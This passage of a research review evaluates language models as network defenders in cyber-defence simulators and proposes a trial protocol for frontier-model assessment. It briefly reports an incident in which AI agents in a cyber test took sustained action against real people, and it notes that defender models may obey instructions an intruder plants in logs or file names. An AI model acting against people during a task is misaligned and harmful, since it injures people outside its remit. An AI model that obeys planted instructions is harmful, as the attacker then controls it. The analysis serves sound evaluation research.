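Doppalapudi and colleagues also conclude that a language model helps much more as executor than as planner. But on the largest network, three different models in the planner's role gave identical results to two decimal places. Either the models' choices of subnet were equivalent or the PPO executor ignored those choices, as the learned executors did when Shaikh and colleagues scrambled their attackers' goals. If the executor ignored the choices, the experiment could not measure the value of better planning. Pairing a PPO planner with a language-model executor would help separate the effects of the two roles, but Doppalapudi and colleagues leave that to future work.

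### Language models and KEEP in CAGE 4

Castro and colleagues' earlier trial had the opposite result. They compared a team of five GPT-4o-mini defenders with a team of five KEEP defenders, which they had retrained with the 8-bit messages. The attackers were the official script and four variants: one scans quickly, one scans stealthily, one concentrates on disruption and one on degrading services.

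Averaged over the five attackers, KEEP scored −493 (standard deviation 96) and GPT-4o-mini scored −2,547 (standard deviation 499). Each team played only two episodes against each attacker. The gap of more than 2,000 points is too large to attribute to chance, but ten episodes per team are too few for finer comparisons, such as which attacker was hardest for the language models.

Against the attacker that concentrates on disruption, the language models scored worse than a team that did nothing. Castro and colleagues partly blame the scoring, because this attacker gained high privileges on a few machines and the penalties hardly reflect that. If the two episodes are representative, the defenders' own actions must also have interfered with users' work more than they protected it.

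The result applies to a small model from July 2024. Castro and colleagues also tried mixed teams, in which one language model defended the headquarters and four KEEP defenders covered the other zones. In these teams, o3-mini (January 2025) lost the fewest points and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) the most. GPT-4o-mini did worse than o3-mini and o1-mini, but the researchers chose it for the full team because it was much faster.

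The prompt may also have suited GPT-4o-mini poorly. Castro and colleagues adopted the expert role and the examples because they seemed to help on average across three models. But in preliminary tests with one language model and four default defenders, GPT-4o-mini scored −2,888 with plain instructions, −3,219 with added examples and −3,810 with the expert role. The low score with the role could also be due to chance.

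### Orders to a busy defender

The most detailed evidence about the models' reasoning comes from o3-mini. Castro and colleagues sorted 499 of its decisions from one mixed-team episode into four groups, according to the reasons it gave:

| Decisions | Typical reasoning |
|---|---|
| 202 | Nothing suspicious has happened, so investigate or place decoys as a precaution |
| 103 | Respond to repeated low-level alerts or a teammate's warning |
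| 93 | An attempt to place a decoy or analyse a machine has failed, so investigate why |
| 101 | A decoy is still being set up, so analyse the machine to check it |

The last group reflects the interface flaw that Rice and colleagues identified in their audit. Castro and colleagues had omitted Sleep, the action for waiting, from the available actions to keep the model active. The model therefore had to issue actions that the simulator would drop, even though its input showed that its last action was still in progress.

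The flaw probably does not explain the low scores. A busy defender could not have done anything else in those steps, and the only discarded action that loses a point is Restore, which o3-mini avoided. But the flaw does undermine the analysis of the model's behaviour, because up to a fifth of the decisions in the log may have had no effect.

Castro and colleagues describe KEEP, one of the defenders compared, as passive because it so often chose Sleep. According to Rice and colleagues, however, KEEP has no Sleep action. The simulator records Sleep whenever a defender is busy, so some of the apparent passivity was probably time spent finishing longer actions.

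The interface caused other weaknesses. The status line could show that a decoy had failed but not why, which left the model to investigate. Each request contained only the current step, so the model, unlike KEEP, had no record of earlier alerts. The prompt described how Restore and blocking traffic disrupt users, which may be why o3-mini avoided Restore.

The model itself caused some of the mistakes. It attributed messages to the wrong teammate, for example reading one from defender 3 as if it came from defender 4, and it sometimes changed the meaning of an action. Clearer message labels might have prevented the first kind of mistake, but the second happened even though the prompt defined every action.

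### Changing the interface but not the model

Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues (2026), in *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy*, measured how much the interface matters. They ran six models from the Grok, Llama, Devstral, Qwen and Gemini families in CAGE 2, with 12 designs for each model and a total of 3,475 episodes of 30 steps each. The Gemini models were 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 2025, and a preview of 3 Flash. The prompts did not include the network's layout, the attacker's methods or any advice on defence.

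In the simplest design, the model reads CybORG's raw output, a long list of processes and connections. In the improved version, ordinary code keeps track of the network for it:

1. The code saves the first observation as a baseline.
2. At each step, it compares every machine's processes and services with the baseline and ignores details that change all the time, such as brief connections.
3. It marks a machine as changed if something new appears, as unknown after a Remove, and as back to baseline after a Restore. It adds the defender's own decoys to the baseline so that they do not look like intrusions.
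4. The model receives a short list of the machines that are not at baseline, with the actions already taken on each, and a compressed history of the episode.

The tracker reduced the points lost by 52% to 76% for four of the six models. The models had not changed, so their poor results with raw observations were largely due to the interface. The tracker contains human expertise, since someone had to decide which changes were worth reporting, but it doesn't recommend any action.

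Bogdanov and colleagues split the defender into a planner and two advisers, which gave most models their best scores. Every model did worse when all three parts were also given tools for questioning, criticising and improving their own answers. With the tools, losses were up to 3.4 times as large, and the models used 1.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Across the study, an episode took about 82,000 tokens on average, or 2,700 per step, while a trained policy uses none.

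The required answer format can also limit a model's performance. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) ran 18 trials on a cyber-deception testbed, using software that accepts only replies in a fixed format. The language model contained the attack in 13 trials. In four others the software rejected its reply as malformed, and in the remaining one the model decided not to act. The formatting problem looks solvable, since Doppalapudi and colleagues could interpret every reply from all six of their models.

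Orange's *Supplemental material to the paper From Zero-Shot to Reward-Aware* provides the prompts, code and logs from a comparison of language models with PPO in CybORG++, which makes the comparison easier to check. The tests covered several attackers and network layouts.

### Language models as teachers

A hybrid can use a language model during training and leave the defence to a fast learned policy. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) describes one such hybrid in CAGE 2. The researchers wrote 100 test questions about network states, used them to choose the best of four small open models with security training, and had that model advise a PPO defender.

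The advice works partly by reducing the probability of every action except the one the language-model teacher recommends. Suppose the policy gives ten actions a 10% chance each, and the method multiplies the other nine probabilities by 0.1. After rescaling, the recommended action has a 53% chance. The multiplier rises during training until the defender chooses for itself. A term in the training objective also pulls the policy towards the teacher's choices. Tholl and colleagues report that a PPO defender with the teacher earned more than twice the reward early in training, and reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner, than one without it.

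In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to adjust the reward instead. The model periodically reads summaries of recent steps in which an intrusion spread and recommends an action for each affected machine. If PPO chose that action in one of those steps, it receives a bonus of up to 0.01 points. The table shows the average scores over 100 steps after 300,000 training steps, with the contest winners for comparison.

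| Defender | CAGE 1, B-line | CAGE 1, Meander | CAGE 2, B-line | CAGE 2, Meander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | −25.9 | −27.7 | −21.5 | −30.4 |
| PPO with a standard form of reward shaping | −34.4 | −18.0 | −24.7 | −34.2 |
| PPO with the language model's advice | −22.3 | −9.7 | −17.9 | −28.6 |
| Contest winner | −8.1 | −4.6 | −13.8 | −16.6 |

The guided defender did better than the other two PPO versions in all four settings but did not match the 2022 contest winners.

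How much the language model contributed is unclear. The code gives small default bonuses for Restore and Remove from the start of training. After each query, it also gives the full bonus for restoring any affected machine that the model did not mention. The first query comes after 20 rounds of 2,048 steps, or about 41,000 steps. By 50,000 steps, the guided defender was 36 points ahead of plain PPO against B-line in CAGE 1, although it had consulted the model at most once. Most of that early lead probably came from the default bonuses or from chance. Testing a version with the hand-written bonuses and no language model would show how much the model added, but Martinez and colleagues do not report such a test.

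Language models can also design the whole reward function. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 how they wanted attackers and defenders in Cyberwheel to behave, and it suggested numerical rewards for each action. The researchers then used these rewards to train policies with reinforcement learning.

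Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained hierarchical defenders for CAGE 4 on a reward that a language model generated. Rice and colleagues note that Jiang's team reported results on that reward and gave no CAGE 4 score. The results therefore cannot show whether the generated reward produced a better defender than the standard one.

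## What the gyms can contribute to assessments of frontier models

Developers and governments test the cyber abilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mostly by having them carry out attacks. Few of these tests include a defender that responds. The tests therefore give little evidence of how well a model would defend a network, or how well an actively defended network would withstand the model's attacks.

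### Current tests of cyber ability

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its tests and risks. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four tests of cyber capability in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, all of them offensive. In ExploitBench, for example, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to build an attack that exploits it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded completely in 222 of 410 runs. It also wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on an old version of Firefox. Another of the four tests, ExploitGym, is a collection of 869 software vulnerabilities to exploit and has no network to defend.

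Anthropic's safety framework defines two tiers of cyber risk, both in terms of attacks. A model in Tier 1 can give useful technical help with known methods, while one in Tier 2 can run whole operations by itself and develop new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. The card's cyber chapter covers defensive work only in its tests of safeguards, which measured how often Anthropic's filters wrongly block tasks such as incident response and containment. Those figures show whether customers can use the model for such work, but they don't measure how well it would perform.

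Government assessments also concentrate on attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of a Chinese model, used ExploitBench. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also builds cyber ranges, in which a model must attack a whole network. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solutions, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and it planned new ones with monitoring and real-time incident response.

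AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has some defences but no active defender. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and that both OpenAI models took it over in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that its machines had automated protection, but no security team, and no person or AI responded to incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. If the attack raised alerts, a responder would have had hours to act on them, so the result doesn't show whether an active defender would have stopped it.

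Two other exercises do test defence:

| Test | The model's task | Opponent | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | Built-in software protections | Stages of the attack completed |
| The Last Ones | Take over a company network | None | Steps completed |
| Zero Energy | Take over a hardened research network | Automated protection, no responders | Whether the model obtains the administrator's password hash |
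| AISI's cloud exercise | Find configuration mistakes in AISI's own platform | None | Real faults found |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Defend a range, or attack it | Another language model | Targets kept from the attacker, and cost |

In the cloud exercise, AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of their research platform, and fixed several real ones. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) is closer to the gyms because language models both attack and defend. It scores the defender by how many flags (hidden pieces of text that the attacker tries to retrieve) it protects. One setup protected every flag at a fraction of another's cost.

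Neither the cyber chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card nor AISI's April evaluation mentions CybORG, the CAGE challenges or any other cyber defence gym. These two documents are a small sample and do not show whether OpenAI or Google uses a gym, or whether Anthropic used one for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November.

### The case for using a gym

A gym cannot show whether a model could break into a well-defended company. In CAGE 4, the attacker picks an exploit from a list of actions and the simulator's rules determine the outcome, so the attacker does not need to be able to write one. In experiments by Shaikh and colleagues, a small language model often disrupted the largest Cyberwheel network, but that does not mean it could disrupt a real network of that size.

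Gyms are better suited to questions about response, such as whether a model contains an intrusion faster than a fixed playbook (the list of prepared responses that a security team follows) and how much ordinary work it interrupts in the process. Both matter for decisions about access to models. Anthropic tries to design safeguards that favour defenders over attackers, but the card's cyber chapter contains no measurement of how much Mythos 5.1 helps a defender. Gyms could measure containment, which is one small part of that help.

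Gyms have several practical advantages for these questions, most obviously that they allow many trials. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 7% to 65%. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, an apparent doubling that could easily be due to chance. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to 21% to 40%.

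A simulator also records which machines the attacker holds, so researchers can check whether a response was needed. In AISI's cloud exercise, by contrast, nobody could know how many mistakes the models had missed. Zero Energy's designers did not know every route through their own network either. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Gyms have faults too, such as the dropped orders in CAGE 4, but researchers can trace them in the code and rerun the episodes.

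Researchers also control the attacker, so they can give every defender the same scripted one and vary only how often it returns to machines it has already compromised. Frontier models are less convenient opponents because they may choose a different route each time, and a single run can take most of a day.

Tests of attack cannot measure needless disruption by a defender. Counting protected flags doesn't measure it either, because a defender could protect every flag by switching off every server. McFadden and colleagues give a similar example, in which a policy locks every account because its reward is badly designed. CAGE 4 does deduct points when users cannot work, although the size of each penalty is open to argument.

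Gyms can also make testing safer. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes an incident in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber test. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls before resuming. A model that can only return the name of a simulated action cannot act against real people in this way, provided researchers give it no other tools.

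Gym trials also suit outside testers, who often have little time with a model before its release. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, an AISI speaker gives this limited time as one reason the institute relied on automated tests early on.

### The case against

The most serious limitation is that the defender only chooses actions from a menu, and the simulator carries them out. A CAGE 4 defender can order an Analyse action, for example, but the simulator does the analysis. The defender never searches a log, writes a patch or corrects a firewall setting. A gym score therefore reflects how well a model chooses responses, and almost none of the skill needed to carry them out.

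Real organisations can have some of these skills and lack others. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes exercises in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two organisations with their permission. One contained the first intrusion quickly, but when the testers resumed from inside its network, they took full control of it through weaknesses in how the organisation managed accounts and access. A gym would have rewarded the quick response but could not have detected the weaknesses.

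The opponents are limited in the same way. AISI found that the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. A gym's scripted attacker, with a handful of actions and fixed probabilities, does none of this, so containing it is weak evidence about whether a defence could contain GPT-6.2 Astra. Hicks and colleagues recommend that gyms support attackers driven by language models. These would behave in more varied ways, but they would still choose from the simulator's list of actions.

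Language models may also obey instructions that an intruder plants in a file name or log entry, a weakness that few gym attackers can exploit. FARLAND had an attacker that tampered with the defender's observations, according to Hicks and colleagues. A gym cannot test for this weakness if its interface converts each alert into a fixed phrase.

Another objection is that the CAGE 4 simulator, the official attacker's probabilities and the code of KEEP and H-MARL Expert are public, so a frontier model may have read them in training. It could then do well because it recognises the scenario. No published trial of language models in gyms has established how large this effect is.

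Test designers can reduce the benefit of memorisation. ExploitBench's graders repeat each successful attack with the program's memory arranged differently, so that a memorised address does not count. A gym could similarly change the names of machines and zones, the attacker's probabilities and the order in which alerts appear.

The interface can determine the result, as the gains from the change-tracking code in CAGE 2 showed. The choice of gym also matters, and Shaikh and colleagues' ranking of attackers reversed between CAGE 4 and the largest Cyberwheel network. A single score from one gym should therefore not be taken as a measure of a model's defensive ability.

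### A protocol for one question

A trial could still test the narrow question of whether a frontier model contains intrusions faster than a fixed playbook without interrupting more of the users' work. CAGE 4 is a reasonable environment for this trial because it has simulated users, two public trained defenders and several attackers that researchers have already described.

The trial would compare these teams of defenders:

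- a team that does nothing
- a hand-written playbook that restores a machine after its second alert and follows the mission's rules on which zones may connect
- KEEP and H-MARL Expert, with their released weights
- the frontier model, with no internet access and the same menu of actions as the playbook

Each team would face four conditions: no attacker, the official script, Wrecker, and a new attacker kept private until the trial ends. Someone who has not worked on the model's prompt or the playbook should write the private attacker. Each team would play 100 episodes in each condition, on the same 100 seeds. Episodes with the same seed start with the same network but diverge as soon as the defenders act differently.

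The playbook and the model should receive the same summary of alerts, with the same memory of earlier steps. Otherwise, the model might win only because it had better information. Running the model a second time on the simulator's standard observation, converted into text, would show how much the summary contributes. The program should request a decision only when a defender is free, to avoid dropped orders. Researchers should finalize the playbook and the prompt on practice networks before the trial begins.

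The share of intrusions contained within a set number of steps is a better measure of containment than the average time to containment, which leaves out intrusions that are never contained. An intrusion could be defined as starting when the attacker gains access to a defended machine and ending when it loses that access. Suppose one defender ends four of ten intrusions after five steps each and never ends the other six, while another ends all ten after nine steps each. The first has the shorter average time, at five steps against nine, but it contains only 40% of the intrusions within ten steps, against 100% for the second. Ten steps is a sensible limit in CAGE 4 because an Analyse takes two steps and a Restore takes five, which leaves three for noticing the problem.

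Counting steps also hides how slowly a model responds. Researchers could set each step to represent 30 seconds, as in the Swedish cyber range. If the model took a minute to reply, its action would then start two steps late. Scores would also reflect the speed advantage of a playbook, which responds immediately.

The results should include the following for each attacker:

- the share of intrusions contained within ten steps
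- the number of machines the attacker held and of disruptions it caused, by zone
- the users' failed work, separated into failures caused by the attacker and by the defender
- the share of Restores on machines where the attacker was absent
- the CAGE 4 score, with the charges for Restore shown separately
- refused, malformed and dropped orders, along with response times and cost

Hicks and colleagues recommend measuring system-level outcomes like these because an average reward shows only how well a defender has optimised that reward. Shaikh and colleagues left total reward out of their comparison because its design differed between the two types of attacker. They counted how often each attack reached each stage, and recalculated every figure from the raw logs with separate code. Recalculating results this way would also be worthwhile in assessments of frontier models.

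Safeguards can change which model a gym tests. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, still block some purely defensive work, and most interfaces then send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A gym score for Fable 5.1 could therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance. Cybersecurity organisations can apply for access to the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

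The cost would be manageable. Five defenders, each acting once per step, would make 2,500 decisions in a 500-step episode. At the 2,700 tokens per step that smaller models used in CAGE 2, the model's 400 episodes would take at most 2.7 billion tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At the same price per token, the trial would cost about $6,200, or as much as 37 such runs. A model that reasons at length before each decision would cost more, and testing the second interface as well would double the cost.

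A hundred episodes per condition would be enough to detect only large differences. If scores varied as much as KEEP's, two teams would have to differ by about 17 points against the official script, or 89 against Wrecker, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Reading the results

| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model does no better than a team that does nothing | This model with this interface is no use in this scenario | Whether a better interface would help |
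| It beats doing nothing but not the playbook | The playbook is the better choice for this menu of actions | Whether the model is good at investigation, patching or configuration |
| It beats the playbook only against the official script | It handles, or recognises, that script | Whether it can contain any other attacker |
| It contains more intrusions but interrupts more work | It trades availability for security | Which defender suits a given organisation |
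| It loses to the trained policies against the official script but beats them against the private attacker | It depends less on one known attacker than they do | Whether any of them is good enough to use |
| It beats the playbook on both measures against every attacker | It chooses well among prepared responses, and deserves a test on an emulated network | Whether it could contain a skilled intruder on a real network |

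The episodes without an attacker are the easiest to interpret. The defender caused any loss beyond that of the do-nothing team, and this result doesn't depend on how realistic the simulated attackers are. Given the results in the Swedish range, a model that fails this part of the trial is a poor candidate for authority over a live network. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because real users are more varied than simulated ones and cause more kinds of false alarm.

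A good result in a gym would show that a model has some benefit to defenders, but it would not justify weaker safeguards against misuse, because the same model might help attackers far more. Only tests such as ExploitBench and Zero Energy address that possibility. A poor result would not show that a model is of little use to attackers, since a model can choose badly among the defensive actions a gym offers and still write excellent exploits.

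How much the interface matters depends on the purpose of the assessment. If a developer wants to know what its model can do, a poor interface makes the model look less capable than it is. But an organisation deciding whether to let a particular system act on its network should test the interface too, because it is part of that system. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense* recommends setting thresholds for authorising defensive agents. Beating a simple playbook in a gym simulation could be an early threshold, and a system that fails should not go on to a more expensive test.
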